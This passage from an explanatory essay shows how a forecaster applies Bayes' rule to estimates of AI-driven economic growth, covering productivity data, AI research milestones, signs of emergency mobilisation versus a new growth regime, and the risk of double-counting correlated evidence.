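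If productivity fails to grow that fast, the likelihoods become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first forecaster's estimate falls from 21% to 13%. A forecaster who would raise her estimate after strong figures but leave it unchanged after weak ones is not following Bayes' rule. She is less likely to make this mistake if she writes down the likelihoods before the figures come out. She should also check for a recession, because output per hour can rise when firms lay off their least productive workers.

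Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. These are important signs of technical progress, but they may not change an economic forecast much. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument allows for rapid technical progress, so the software milestone might have a likelihood of 0.7 under the ordinary model, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 under the other two models. Reaching that milestone would then raise the forecast only from 21% to 23%.

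Evidence of automated research could matter more if it showed that feedback had crossed the threshold Cunningham and colleagues describe. For example, controlled trials at AI companies might show that each extra point on the capabilities index raises research output by well over 15%. Even then, the forecaster would need to know whether AI was also improving outside programming and mathematics.

Other observations would help distinguish emergency-speed change from a new growth regime. Guaranteed government purchases of AI systems, suspended licensing rules and hurried factory construction would fit an emergency. A new regime would be more likely if firms were also using AI for work that had long needed people, such as nursing and building repairs, and output kept growing after the emergency spending ended.

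The forecaster has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If productivity and company profits both rise sharply in 2029, the two increases probably have a common cause. Treating the profits as a separate observation with the same three likelihoods would raise the forecast from 35% to 50%, even though she might have learned almost nothing new.
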